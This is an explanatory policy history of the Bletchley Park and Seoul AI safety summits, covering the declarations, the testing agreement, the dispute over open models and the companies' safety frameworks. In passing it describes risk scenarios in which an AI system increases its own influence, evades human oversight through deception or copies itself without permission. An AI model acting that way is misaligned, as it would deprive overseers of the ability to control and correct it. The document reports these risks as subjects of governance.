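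There is better documentary evidence that Sunak wanted to raise Britain's standing after Brexit, because the government said so. In its press release of 7 June, it claimed that leaving the EU allowed Britain to act "more quickly and agilely", and ranked the country third in AI behind the United States and China. A global regulator in London would have given Britain some influence over an industry in which its only leading laboratory belonged to Google. *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, a commentary from Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government written just after the summit, called the event something of a coup for Sunak. At the height of the Brexit crisis, few people would have expected other countries to let Britain lead on such a subject.

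Sunak also wanted to attract technology companies. The government used the announcement of the summit to promote British technology, saying that the AI sector was worth £3.7 billion to the economy and employed 50,000 people, that OpenAI and Anthropic had opened offices in London, and that Palantir would make Britain its European headquarters for AI development. Sunak had studied at Stanford University and knew many people in Silicon Valley. Critics took this as a sign that the companies had captured him, as in POLITICO's investigation that autumn. The request for model weights is evidence against the strongest version of this charge, since the companies thought it out of the question, but its quick withdrawal shows that they had a good deal of influence. In any case, a government that wants companies to invest in the country is unlikely to treat them harshly, even if its leader is worried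 about extinction.

The evidence that Sunak was thinking of his legacy is the weakest. O'Malley wrote that the summit was partly his attempt to "cement himself a political legacy", but this is a journalist's inference about his motives. The circumstances make it plausible. Sunak's party was far behind in the polls, he had to call an election within about 18 months of the announcement, and few voters were likely to choose a party for its policy on frontier AI. He could hold a summit before he left office, but it could have failed embarrassingly if the important guests had stayed away. The Institute for Government's *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off* noted that concrete results had not been guaranteed in advance.

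### His later view of regulation

Sunak lost the election in July 2024. In November 2025 he told the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson that "the right thing to do here is not to regulate", because companies such as OpenAI were "working really well" with the researchers in London who tested their models. In *ChatGPT Has Been Handed the Right to Self-Rule*, Olson (2025) took this as a sign that his view of AI's risks had softened considerably.

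Sunak had been reluctant to regulate even when he was most vocal about the risks, so this was less of a reversal than it looks. His white paper called action on foundation models premature, and a few days before the summit he said that Britain would not "rush to regulate". When he spoke in June 2023 of making Britain the home of "global AI safety regulation", he meant an international body, and his government never introduced a bill to control the companies at home.

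But Sunak's position had changed. In February 2024 his government wrote that it expected all countries to eventually want binding requirements for the most capable systems, so the disagreement at that point was about timing. By late 2025 he was presenting voluntary testing as a substitute for law. He was also no longer disinterested, having recently become an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft, though he said he would give the fees to charity.

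## Bletchley Park, November 2023

Before the summit opened at Bletchley Park on 1 November 2023, the UN Security Council and the G7 had both discussed advanced AI, and China had published its own proposals for governing it. Britain had to find a role for the summit that other bodies were not already filling, and decide whether to invite China.

### Preparations from July to October

Britain used its July 2023 presidency of the UN Security Council to call the Council's first formal meeting on AI, held on the 18th. Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a briefing published the day before, describes the meeting as one of the signature events of the British presidency.

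The UN secretary-general was more alarmed than most heads of government had been. In *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, Guterres (2023) said that the creators of generative AI had themselves warned of "potentially catastrophic and existential risks", and he welcomed calls for a new UN body to help govern the technology. He named the International Atomic Energy Agency, the International Civil Aviation Organization and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as possible templates. These bodies do very different jobs, since the first sends inspectors into nuclear plants and the last only reviews published research. Guterres said AI would be hard to govern because the public could already use powerful models, anyone could move them across borders almost without trace, and private companies led the field. As a first step, he promised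 an advisory board that would report on the options by the end of the year.

According to the United Nations' meeting summary, *Artificial Intelligence*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told the UN Security Council that governments could not leave AI development to companies alone and needed reliable ways to test what models could do. The other expert, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, thought current systems had no real understanding but said AI carried a risk of human extinction in both the near and long term. China's ambassador warned that AI must not become a "runaway horse" and wanted the UN to have the central coordinating role, while the United States warned against using AI to censor or repress people (Arab News, *UN Security Council meets for first time on AI risks*, 2023).

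The G7 had started its own work on AI at its Hiroshima meeting in May, under Japan's presidency. On 30 October its leaders endorsed guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The code has eleven points, most of which resemble the promises companies had made to the White House in July. Under the code, developers should look for risks that include weapons, cyberattacks and threats to democracy. According to the UK government's summary of the summit, participants at Bletchley Park expected the code to become a baseline for the leading developers. The code covered much of what a summit on frontier AI might have produced, but seven rich democracies had written it, and it gave no government a role in testing models.

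On 4 September, the UK government published five objectives for the summit, none of which was a treaty. It wanted a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI, a process for international collaboration, measures for individual organisations to take, areas for joint research (including on how to test models), and a demonstration of the good that safe AI could do. In the press release announcing the venue, *Iconic Bletchley Park to host UK AI Safety Summit in early November*, ministers had named Matt Clifford and Jonathan Black to negotiate with other countries and AI companies. Clifford ran a firm that invests in technology start-ups, and Black was a civil servant on leave at Oxford. Clifford later said he had worked in the technology department for only ten weeks.

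According to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction for participants and the public, the summit would focus on misuse, such as help with biological or cyber attacks, and on loss of control. The government thought existing international processes and national governments could better deal with other risks from AI, including misinformation, discrimination and mass automation. It also planned to limit the event to around 100 people. Much of the later criticism was about the narrow focus and the limit on attendance.

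The UK government's discussion paper on capabilities and risks, released in the last week of October, was broader than the summit. Officials stressed that it was not government policy. Its reviewers included Paul Christiano, who had long worked on the problem of control, and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who is sceptical of many claims about AI. The paper covers societal harms, misuse and loss of control, and its evidence is firmest on societal harms. For example, developers had tried to prevent discrimination by removing race and gender from training data, but this generally failed because models could infer both from names and other details. The section on biological weapons is more tentative because studies had not yet compared chatbots with an ordinary web search, so nobody knew how much a chatbot added.

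Officials described two ways in which people might lose control of AI. In one, an AI system acts to increase its own influence. In the other, organisations hand over more and more decisions because AI is cheaper or makes them better, until taking them back would cost too much. Their paper also explains why companies might spend too little on safety. Like a factory that pollutes a river, a developer does not bear the full cost of the harm it causes, and a careful company may lose ground to less careful competitors. Economists usually treat this as a reason for regulation.

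In a speech at the Royal Society on 26 October, Sunak listed risks from AI including terrorism, cybercrime and, "in the most unlikely but extreme cases", a complete loss of control (Sunak, 2023, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*). He told people not to lose sleep over loss of control, and said that some experts thought it would never happen. But he thought political leaders had to act because the consequences would be so serious and so many developers had given warnings. He announced that Britain would set up an AI Safety Institute and proposed an international panel of experts, inspired by the IPCC, to report on the state of the science. He said he would not rush to regulate, and asked how a government could write sensible laws for something it did not yet fully understand.

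The next day seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, published their safety policies at the government's request. Officials published their own account of good practice alongside them, so that readers could compare the two.

### The invitation to China

James Cleverly, the foreign secretary, confirmed in September that Britain would invite China. Newspapers had just reported that police had arrested a parliamentary researcher on suspicion of spying for Beijing. He denied it, and prosecutors eventually dropped the case. Several Conservative MPs already thought Sunak too soft on China. In October his predecessor, Liz Truss, wrote to ask him to withdraw the invitation. She argued that the Chinese government saw AI as a way to control its people, and that nobody could expect it to honour what the summit agreed.

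Sunak replied in his speech that there could be "no serious strategy for AI" without at least trying to involve all the leading AI powers. He had the better argument on this point. Truss was probably right that a declaration would not change how China used AI at home, but the summit was not going to ask China for anything that depended on trust. A statement about global risks would also have carried much less weight without China, which was second to the United States in AI by most measures. There was a stronger case for excluding China from shared testing, because governments that share the results of safety tests may reveal to a rival which attacks work.

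On 18 October, before Sunak's speech, Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative at a forum in Beijing for countries in China's Belt and Road investment programme. Parts of it were close to the British position. The Chinese government called for testing and for rules graded by risk, wanted AI to remain under human control, and warned against its misuse by terrorists.

Other parts were about power between states. China said that every country, whatever its size or political system, should have an equal right to develop and use AI, and that governments should respect one another's sovereignty. It opposed the use of technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" to hold other countries back. This was obviously aimed at the United States, which had tightened its limits on chip exports the day before Xi spoke. China also wanted developing countries to have more say, and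 supported discussions at the UN about a new international institution. This gave it an alternative to offer governments that disliked a process run from London. On the first day at Bletchley Park, China's vice-minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, repeated the point about equal rights.

### The two days

About 150 people came to Bletchley Park. A week later, on 8 November, Clifford described the event to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, alongside Emran Mian, the senior official for digital technology in the department that had organised it.

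The first day was meant to be "broad and inclusive", in Clifford's words, and China participated fully. After the opening speeches, the participants divided into eight round tables. The chairs' notes, published as the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), show a wider range of opinion than the official agreements. A group on misuse, chaired by Canada's innovation minister, thought that GPT-4 and its equivalents made attacks "slightly easier" for people without much skill, and that this would get worse. Josephine Teo, a Singaporean minister, chaired the discussion on loss of control. Her group agreed that current models posed no existential risk, but found too little evidence to rule it out for future ones. It considered a pause in some kinds of development, which the open letter had called for in March, but noted that a pause would work only if governments could stop others from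 evading it.

Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired a group that applied the word "existential" to threats that AI already posed to democracy and human rights. It wanted governments to start by enforcing existing laws, such as those on privacy and liability. Michelle Donelan, Britain's technology secretary, chaired the group on company safety policies. It concluded that these policies had to improve within months and could not replace government regulation, although her own government had no plans for a law. The scientists' group thought current models were "not the answer" and wanted new designs that were safe from the start, with off switches that nobody could remove.

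At each table, researchers from the government's taskforce presented early test results. In one demonstration, a model gave less ambitious advice when given cues that the user was working class. Mian admitted that other scientists had not yet reviewed much of this work.

The second day had two main meetings. Donelan chaired one for ministers from all the countries present, including China, who agreed to support a scientific report led by Yoshua Bengio. Sunak chaired the other, on testing models before release, with the G7 countries, the European Union, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and the leading western AI companies. MPs had read that China had refused to sign up to the testing plan. Clifford told them there had been no disagreement, because organisers had always intended this session for like-minded countries only.

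He gave two reasons for leaving China out. The first was jurisdiction, because Chinese AI companies served only customers in China and western companies served none there, which put them "in two separate universes". The second was that testing would be quite intrusive, so it suited only countries with similar values and a long history of security cooperation.

The second reason explains the guest list much better. India, Brazil and Kenya were all at Bletchley Park and had plenty of OpenAI and Google users, but they weren't in Sunak's session either. The two universes were also less separate than Clifford suggested. In August 2023 the Chinese company Alibaba had published the weights of a language model for anyone in the world to download.

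Aaron Bell, one of the MPs, asked what it would mean for everyone else if China stayed outside the testing plan. Clifford, who said he was no expert on China, replied that its controls on AI companies were already much stricter than any in the West, partly because a state without free speech has to restrict what its chatbots say. He hoped that standards would converge even if the two sides never tested together. This was only partly reassuring, because a chatbot that avoids politically sensitive subjects may still be able to help someone plan a biological attack.

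### The Declaration

The 28 countries and the European Union agreed to the Bletchley Declaration on the first day. The countries included Saudi Arabia, Ukraine, Indonesia and three African states (Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda). Russia was not among them. New Zealand joined the declaration almost a year later.

What counts as frontier AI had been contentious before the negotiations, according to Clifford. One reason was that AI companies had already defined the term themselves. In July, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, and defined frontier models as those that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing ones. That definition excluded every model the four companies were already selling. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* quotes Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London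 research body, who called "frontier models" an "undefinable moving-target term" that kept existing models out of regulation.

The governments instead wrote "match or exceed", which covered GPT-4 and any equally capable model. That answered half of Strait's objection, but an older model could still drop out of the definition while remaining just as dangerous.

The Bletchley Declaration covers harms in two passages. The first lists bias, fairness, privacy, human rights, transparency and deceptive content, and calls all of these issues "critically important", but mostly refers them to work already under way elsewhere. The second covers risks from frontier AI, including deliberate misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", a phrase taken almost directly from AI safety research. The governments were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology,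 and about systems that might amplify disinformation. They explained that the risks are hard to predict because nobody fully understands what the models can do. The United States and China both signed the declaration, which acknowledges that AI could cause "catastrophic" harm. American officials had set such worries aside seven years earlier.

The Declaration's commitments are much weaker than its warnings. Its joint agenda has two parts. Countries would identify the risks that concerned them all and build shared scientific evidence about them, and each would write its own "risk-based policies". The phrases "as appropriate" and "where appropriate" appear five times. The governments also promised to support an international network of research on frontier safety and to meet again in 2024. They said only that developers of unusually powerful systems had a "particularly strong responsibility"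 for safety, and encouraged them to be open about how they would measure and reduce the dangers.

In the declaration, the governments did not set a level of capability that would be too dangerous to release, or give anyone the task of checking on progress. They did not mention open models, the supply of chips or military AI. Some participants raised military AI, but pointed to a separate meeting that the Netherlands and South Korea had hosted in February.

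Clifford told the MPs that the text had to stay "relatively high-level" to bring in China. His account seems fair. China and the United States could agree that the risks existed because doing so required nothing of them, and one or both would probably have rejected a text that imposed real duties. Clifford said that in the summer his team would have been content just to get AI safety onto the international agenda.

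### The testing agreement

The testing agreement was supposed to be the practical result of the summit. In making the case for it, Clifford told the MPs that OpenAI had finished GPT-4 in the summer of 2022 and then tested it for six months, mostly with its own staff. He thought this responsible but doubted that it would happen again, because OpenAI had no serious competitor in chatbots at the time, whereas by late 2023 each month of testing gave its rivals a month's advantage. He said companies also could not test properly for some dangers, because they lacked governments' secret knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks. Time was also short, because he expected the models of 2024 to cost between 10 and 100 times as much to train as GPT-4, which had reportedly cost about $60 million, and to have abilities that nobody could foresee.

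The parties were ten countries (the G7 members, Australia, Singapore and South Korea), the European Union and nine companies. The published list has ten company names because Google and Google DeepMind appear separately. Seven of the nine had made the White House commitments in July. Clifford's team added Mistral, a new French company that publishes its models openly, and Elon Musk's xAI.

Accounts differ on what the parties agreed. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the statement the parties issued, is the most cautious. In it, governments and companies recognise "the importance of bringing together" the two sides to collaborate on testing the next generation of models. Tests should take place before and after release and should cover national security, public safety and harm to society. Governments plan to invest in their own ability to test, work towards common standards, and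 share results with other countries where a model will be used, if they can do so safely. The statement does not include a promise by any company to hand over a model.

The UK government went further in its summary of the summit, saying that the companies "agreed that they would support" independent testing of the next version of their models, and that governments and companies had agreed to "state-led testing" before release. Clifford told the MPs that the companies had agreed to provide access for tests of extreme risks to national security. He may have been describing what the company heads said in the room, or the separate deals that Britain had been negotiating with OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic since June. When Dawn Butler, a Labour MP, pressed him, he conceded that the agreement was not a law and that in theory the companies could "renege and walk away from it tomorrow".

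Clifford said that testers should get a model in the same form as the public will. If a company is going to offer a chatbot, testers can use the chatbot. If customers will be able to train the model further on their own data, testers should do that too. If the company is going to publish the weights, testers need the complete model. This approach is sensible, but it would miss abilities that only a thief with the full weights could bring out.

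The statement did not specify how long before release a company should provide its model, or what should happen if the tests went badly. A government that found a serious danger could ask the company to wait, but the agreement gave it no power to insist. The statement also assigned the main responsibility for testing to the country where a developer is based. Seven of the nine companies were American, or eight counting Google DeepMind with its parent, so most of that responsibility fell to the United States. Britain would still need the goodwill of the companies and the US government.

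The supporting statements the British government collected show how differently the partners saw the plan. In the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, Sunak calls it a "historic agreement". Australia's deputy prime minister says that voluntary commitments "will not be meaningful without more accountability". The German government is noncommittal, saying that it is "interestedly taking notice" of the new British institute.

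### Objections and replies

Most of the objections concerned the guest list and the agenda. On 30 October more than a hundred campaign groups, unions and experts, including Britain's Trades Union Congress, wrote to Sunak that he had shut out people already affected by AI at work and elsewhere. Mian told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee that the criticism was "slightly overdone". The government had held workshops beforehand with bodies such as the Royal Society and the Alan Turing Institute, and the civil society groups that attended held differing views. He was right about the mix of groups, which included the Ada Lovelace Institute and New York's AI Now Institute, a persistent critic of large technology companies. A small meeting was also easier to organise in ten weeks. But most of the companies' critics had been offered a workshop, while the company heads had places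 in the session with heads of government.

Poorer countries had a related complaint. Clifford reported that participants talked a good deal about "AI takers and AI makers". All the companies that could afford to train the largest models were in the United States, China or London, and the rest of the world would have to accept what they built. Britain and its partners announced £80 million for AI projects in Africa, which was welcome but would not change who built the models.

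Many critics thought Britain had put distant dangers ahead of harm that was already happening. In September, Davies and Birtwistle (2023) had listed both bias and misuse among the risks in *Seizing the 'AI moment'*, written for the Ada Lovelace Institute, and warned that consensus at the summit would not be easy. In a London speech on the day the summit opened, Kamala Harris asked whether it is not existential for an old man when he loses his health care because of a faulty algorithm. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* agrees that the summit brought long-term risks to the forefront, but also calls it a substantive contribution to governing AI.

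Clifford rejected the distinction between long-term and short-term risks because he expected much more powerful models within 12 months. He and Mian also said that bias counted as a safety risk and that the summit had discussed it. It had, but the government had said beforehand that such problems belonged elsewhere. The change may have been partly a response to the criticism.

The British position left present harms to other institutions, so somebody needed to check that those institutions could deal with them. The weakness of that position became clearer when the committee's chairman, Greg Clark, asked what was happening elsewhere. The government had created a voluntary standard under which public bodies could publish details of the algorithms they used, but Clark said it had produced only six reports in over a year. When he asked whether the Electoral Commission had the powers to deal with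 faked videos during an election, Mian did not know.

One form of the charge of company influence was the familiar complaint that rules on the most capable models would keep out smaller competitors. Clifford answered that the summit had done the opposite, because companies building unusually powerful models would face extra scrutiny and small firms using those models would face none. His answer to this particular complaint is convincing, since nothing agreed at Bletchley Park put a burden on start-ups.

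It is less convincing against the suspicion that the companies wanted to avoid regulation altogether. They made a promise they could withdraw, and the host government announced that it would not rush to legislate. On the evening the summit ended, Sunak interviewed Musk on stage in London and asked him friendly questions, having just invited Musk's company to submit to testing. The companies had little reason to be unhappy with the outcome, but none of this proves that they dictated it, and Sunak had opposed early regulation before he met them.

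Several participants at the summit said that voluntary promises would eventually need a legal basis. Others suggested that companies should have to prove some models safe before releasing them, or that governments should test models during training. The UK government recorded these ideas as matters for later summits. The MPs had recommended a narrow AI bill and were annoyed that the King's Speech on 7 November, which set out the government's planned laws, did not include one. Mian replied that regulators had not yet shown that they lacked powers, and that the government would wait for evidence.

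Sunak argued that nobody can regulate what they do not understand. That is a good argument against detailed rules on how to build a model, but a much weaker one against a law requiring companies to let the government test their models, because he proposed to gain that understanding through testing.

The United States drew some of the attention away from the summit. Biden signed his executive order two days before it began. On the summit's first day, Harris confirmed in a London speech that there would be an American AI Safety Institute, six days after Sunak had announced the British one as the world's first. Clark thought Britain was already behind. The American institute would give regulators technical guidance on discrimination and on labelling AI content, and the White House had drafted detailed rules for the government's own use of AI. Mian said Britain was moving quickly on frontier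 safety and did some of the other work through different bodies. Clifford instead stressed that the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, had warmly endorsed British leadership from the stage at Bletchley Park.

The American announcements embarrassed the hosts a little, but they also made the testing plan more credible. The agreement left most of the testing to the United States, which had just created a body that might do it. The executive order also made reporting compulsory, which the summit could not have done.

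### The dispute over open models

When Clark asked which subjects had been hardest to agree on, Clifford mentioned open models first. A company releases a model openly by publishing its weights, so that anyone can copy, study and change it. Meta had done this in July with Llama 2, and Mistral in September with its first model.

Supporters of open release argued that powerful systems were safer when many people could examine them, and that otherwise a few American companies would control the technology. On the eve of the summit, Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, published a statement making these arguments, which Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, signed. Open release also helps safety research, because outside researchers need a model's weights to study its internal workings.

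Opponents of open release answered that a company cannot take back weights it has published, as Anderljung and colleagues had argued in July. The discussion paper notes that removing an open model's safeguards is fairly cheap. Yi Zeng's round table shared the opponents' concern but also recognised the benefits of open release and asked for more discussion. The scientists' group suggested that a model's size should matter, and that people should argue about the subject "not too heatedly".

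Part of this disagreement was about evidence. Many supporters of open models believed that those of 2023 added little to what a web search could find. If they were right, publishing the models did almost no harm and considerable good. The argument against release depended mostly on models that did not exist yet. A government could accept both points and allow open release up to some level of danger, but nobody at Bletchley Park could say what that level was.

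The question of open models also affected the testing agreement, because testing an open model can prevent harm only if it happens before release. Meta and Mistral took part in Sunak's session, but the resulting statement does not say whether a bad test result should stop a company from publishing a model's weights.

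## Seoul, May 2024

Governments had promised at Bletchley Park to meet again in 2024. South Korea and the United Kingdom hosted the second summit together on 21 and 22 May, partly online. Its best-known result was a promise by sixteen AI companies to publish, before the next summit in France, the level of risk at which they would refuse to build or release a model.

### A smaller summit with a wider agenda

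On the first day, President Yoon Suk Yeol and Rishi Sunak chaired a video meeting of leaders. Ministers met in person in Seoul on the second day, while South Korea's foreign ministry held a separate AI Global Forum in the same place with mostly the same guests. CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* (2024) calls the event a "mini summit", with lower attendance and a little less news coverage than Bletchley Park. The hosts invited China only to the ministers' meeting.

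Yoon said in his opening speech that the summit would "expand the scope of discussion to innovation and inclusivity". In the summit's documents, innovation includes helping small companies and public services to use AI, and inclusivity includes sharing the benefits with developing countries. Inclusivity suited poorer countries, which had complained at Bletchley Park that they would have to accept whatever the rich ones built. Innovation suited South Korea, which had its own industry to promote, including Naver, which trains language models, and Samsung, which makes chips. The country's science minister used the summit to advertise low-power chips for AI.

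Some critics thought the new topics diluted what had made the first summit unusual, since many other international bodies already discussed the economic side of AI. CSIS saw some merit in this criticism. But the Seoul documents are more specific about extreme risks than the Bletchley Declaration, so the wider agenda did not obviously distract from safety.

### The Frontier AI Safety Commitments

The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the first sixteen signatories. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu AI from China. Zhipu's signature was the most surprising, because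 Britain had kept China out of the testing plan six months earlier. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, reported on 7 February 2025, days before the Paris summit, that four more companies had joined: Nvidia, the American start-up Magic, and the Chinese firms MiniMax and 01.AI.

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text, which has eight numbered clauses. Under clause I, a company assesses the risks of its frontier models before releasing them and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It should consider the results of outside tests as well as its own.

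The main new duty, in Clause II, is to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless the company reduced them. The company must explain how it chose the thresholds, give specific examples, and monitor how close its models are to crossing them. A note adds that it should be possible to tell whether a model has crossed one.

In clause III the company promises to explain how it will keep risks below the thresholds, for instance by changing how a model behaves or protecting unreleased weights from theft. Under clause IV, a company whose model reaches a threshold anyway may continue only if it judges that its safeguards would bring the remaining risk back below that threshold. If no safeguards can do that, it promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The promises American companies made to the White House in July 2023 included no similar commitment.

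The remaining clauses cover how companies would carry out the first four. Companies would keep improving their methods (V), assign people and money to the work (VI), and publish what they were doing unless this would increase the risk or reveal too many commercial secrets (VII). They would also explain how outsiders were involved in checking them (VIII). Each company had to publish all this in a safety framework by the French summit, almost nine months later.

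Bengio and colleagues call promises of this kind "if-then commitments". In the version of OpenAI's framework in force at the end of 2025, for example, a model reaches the "High" level in biology if it can give a novice with basic technical training meaningfully more help in creating a known biological or chemical threat than the tools available in 2021 could. If tests show that a model has reached this level, OpenAI must not release it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the "Critical" level, where a model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development.

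Each company chooses its own threshold, decides how to test, and assesses whether the remaining risk is low enough. The Seoul text also allows companies' approaches to "evolve in the future" as long as they explain the changes publicly. It defines those approaches as everything in clauses I to VIII, so a company could revise even its promise to stop.

Some of the people quoted in the British press release praised the commitments but did not expect them to be enough. Yoshua Bengio said other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany them, and Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, hoped they would lay the foundation for national laws.

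### What the governments signed

The leaders of ten countries and the European Union agreed to the Seoul Declaration on the first day. The same governments had backed the testing plan at Bletchley Park. In the text, published in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), they called safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals" and took note of the companies' commitments. In an annex they said they wanted to build an international network for AI safety science.

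Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union agreed to a longer statement the next day. It describes two kinds of capability that could pose severe risks. A frontier model might "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in making or using chemical or biological weapons. It might also evade human oversight, for example through deception or by copying itself without permission. The Bletchley Declaration had mentioned biotechnology and "issues of control", but had not said what a model would have to be able to do to pose such risks.

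The ministers planned to work with companies, academics and civil society to identify the thresholds at which such risks would become severe without safeguards. They had "the ambition of developing proposals" before the French summit. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024) described this as an agreement to develop shared risk thresholds, and Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines* (2024) used the stronger term "red lines" in its headline. The statement sets no thresholds, and governments had not agreed on any by the time they met in Paris.

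Michelle Donelan explained that companies would set the thresholds beyond which they promised not to release a model, while countries would work out where risks became severe. Because there were no government thresholds, officials could check whether a company's own were too lenient only by comparing them with its competitors'.

China signed neither the leaders' declaration, nor its annex, nor the ministerial statement. The British government said that China had taken part in person and joined the discussions on safety, but did not explain why it had not signed. Brazil and Ireland had also agreed to the Bletchley Declaration but were not on the Seoul list, while Mexico and New Zealand were new. After the Bletchley Park summit, Matt Clifford had told MPs that its declaration had to be vague to include China. The Seoul statement was more precise and China did not sign it, which fits his explanation,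 though China may have had other reasons.

### Who published a framework

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had safety frameworks when they signed. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (September 2024) counts four companies with a framework (these three and Magic, which had not yet signed) and 13 signatories that still had to publish one. Several of the 13, including Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, did so in the first ten days of February 2025, just before the deadline.

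METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and grew out of the Alignment Research Center, keeps a list of published frameworks called *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. METR had helped to invent such frameworks in 2023, so it had an interest in their success, but it is easy to check whether a document exists. An early version of the list, compiled when OpenAI's framework was still labelled "Beta", shows that ten of the original sixteen companies had published something, though xAI had published only a draft. Nine days after the Paris summit opened, the Midas Project (2025), a campaign group, applied a stricter test and reported that most of the sixteen, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not met every part of the promise.

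Nvidia published a framework later in 2025, which brought METR's count to twelve of the twenty signatories.

| Signatories | Framework by December 2025 |
|---|---|
| Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI | Published by early 2025 |
| xAI | Draft in early 2025, final version in August |
| Nvidia | Published later in 2025 |
| IBM | Summary of its existing AI governance only |
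| Samsung | Framework for AI that runs on its devices |
| 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | None |

Other counts differ mainly in how they treat IBM and Samsung. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight companies that broke the promise, including both. None of the three Chinese signatories published a framework, but neither did Mistral or Inflection. Inflection's co-founder Reid Hoffman had said in the Seoul press release that he looked forward to discussing "our safety framework" in France. The company had a partial excuse, since Microsoft had hired most of its staff two months before the summit. The commitments apply only to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a company that had fallen behind might argue that it had nothing to report, but the text does not exempt it from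 publishing.

### What reviewers found missing

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI compared the twelve documents with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each framework from 0 to 100% on 65 criteria. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The scores were low partly because the standard was deliberately demanding. But a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most companies could have improved a great deal by adopting practices that others already used.

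The frameworks cover a few known dangers, usually weapons, cyberattacks and some form of loss of control, and almost none describes a process for finding others. They are also vague about how much risk is too much. Aviation regulators want a catastrophic failure of an airliner to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours, while the AI companies mostly use words such as "severe" and "acceptable". The Seoul text says it should be possible to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, but such wording makes that hard for an outsider. For loss of control, most frameworks list research the companies hope to do rather than safeguards they will use.

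Oversight is also weak. Seven of the twelve frameworks do not mention internal audit. Anthropic promised an outside review, about once a year, of whether it had followed its procedures, but not of whether they worked. At OpenAI, a safety group advises on releases, but the company's leaders can decide without it. The board can overrule them. No company promised to let outside testers publish their findings without interference.

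The December 2025 update of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) compares the twelve companies' conditions for halting a model's development or release. Nine had conditions for halting release and eight for halting development. Only six had both: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Clause IV covers both, so fewer than a third of the twenty signatories had included the whole commitment in their policies.

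Some companies also took a different view of which risks to cover. Cohere's framework covers malware, child sexual exploitation and discrimination, and explicitly excludes systems that copy themselves, on the grounds that research on such risks is immature. Its chief executive had said in Seoul that the industry should concentrate on the problems most likely to arise. That position is defensible but hard to reconcile with a promise to publish a framework "focused on severe risks".

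These reviews judge documents, and a company may behave better or worse than its framework suggests. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a report on its tests, although it had promised to share such results. They also disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third in their ranking. Rankings also depend heavily on what reviewers count. SaferAI put Meta just ahead of Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch, which looks at safety practice more broadly, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

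### How the frameworks changed

Several companies have revised their frameworks since, and not always to make them stricter. xAI's draft contained specific capability thresholds that were missing from the final version of August 2025. The month before, xAI had released Grok 4, whose results on cyberattack tests exceeded the thresholds in the draft. In April 2025 OpenAI stopped treating persuasion as one of the risks its framework tracks. It also allowed itself to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its list of risks. Stelling and colleagues found that companies had sometimes weakened promises without a clear justification, although the Seoul text requires them to give their reasons.

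The most important revision was to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which was the first framework of this kind when it appeared in September 2023 and a model for the others. Until early 2026, Anthropic described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. A new version, built around published safety roadmaps and risk reports, took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company dropped its pledge to pause when it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors.

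The case for this change is that a pause by one company does little good if less careful ones take its place. OpenAI's founders had given a similar reason for starting their company in 2015. But companies are most tempted to cut corners in a close race, so the new condition removes the pledge when it would have been most useful. If every developer reasons this way, none of them will stop unless the others do.

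It is not clear whether Anthropic broke its Seoul commitment. Clause IV commits companies not to develop a model whose risks they cannot keep below their thresholds, and makes no exception for competition. But the text also lets companies change their approach if they explain why in public, which makes the commitment difficult to break, at least for a company that announces what it is doing.

### From promises to law

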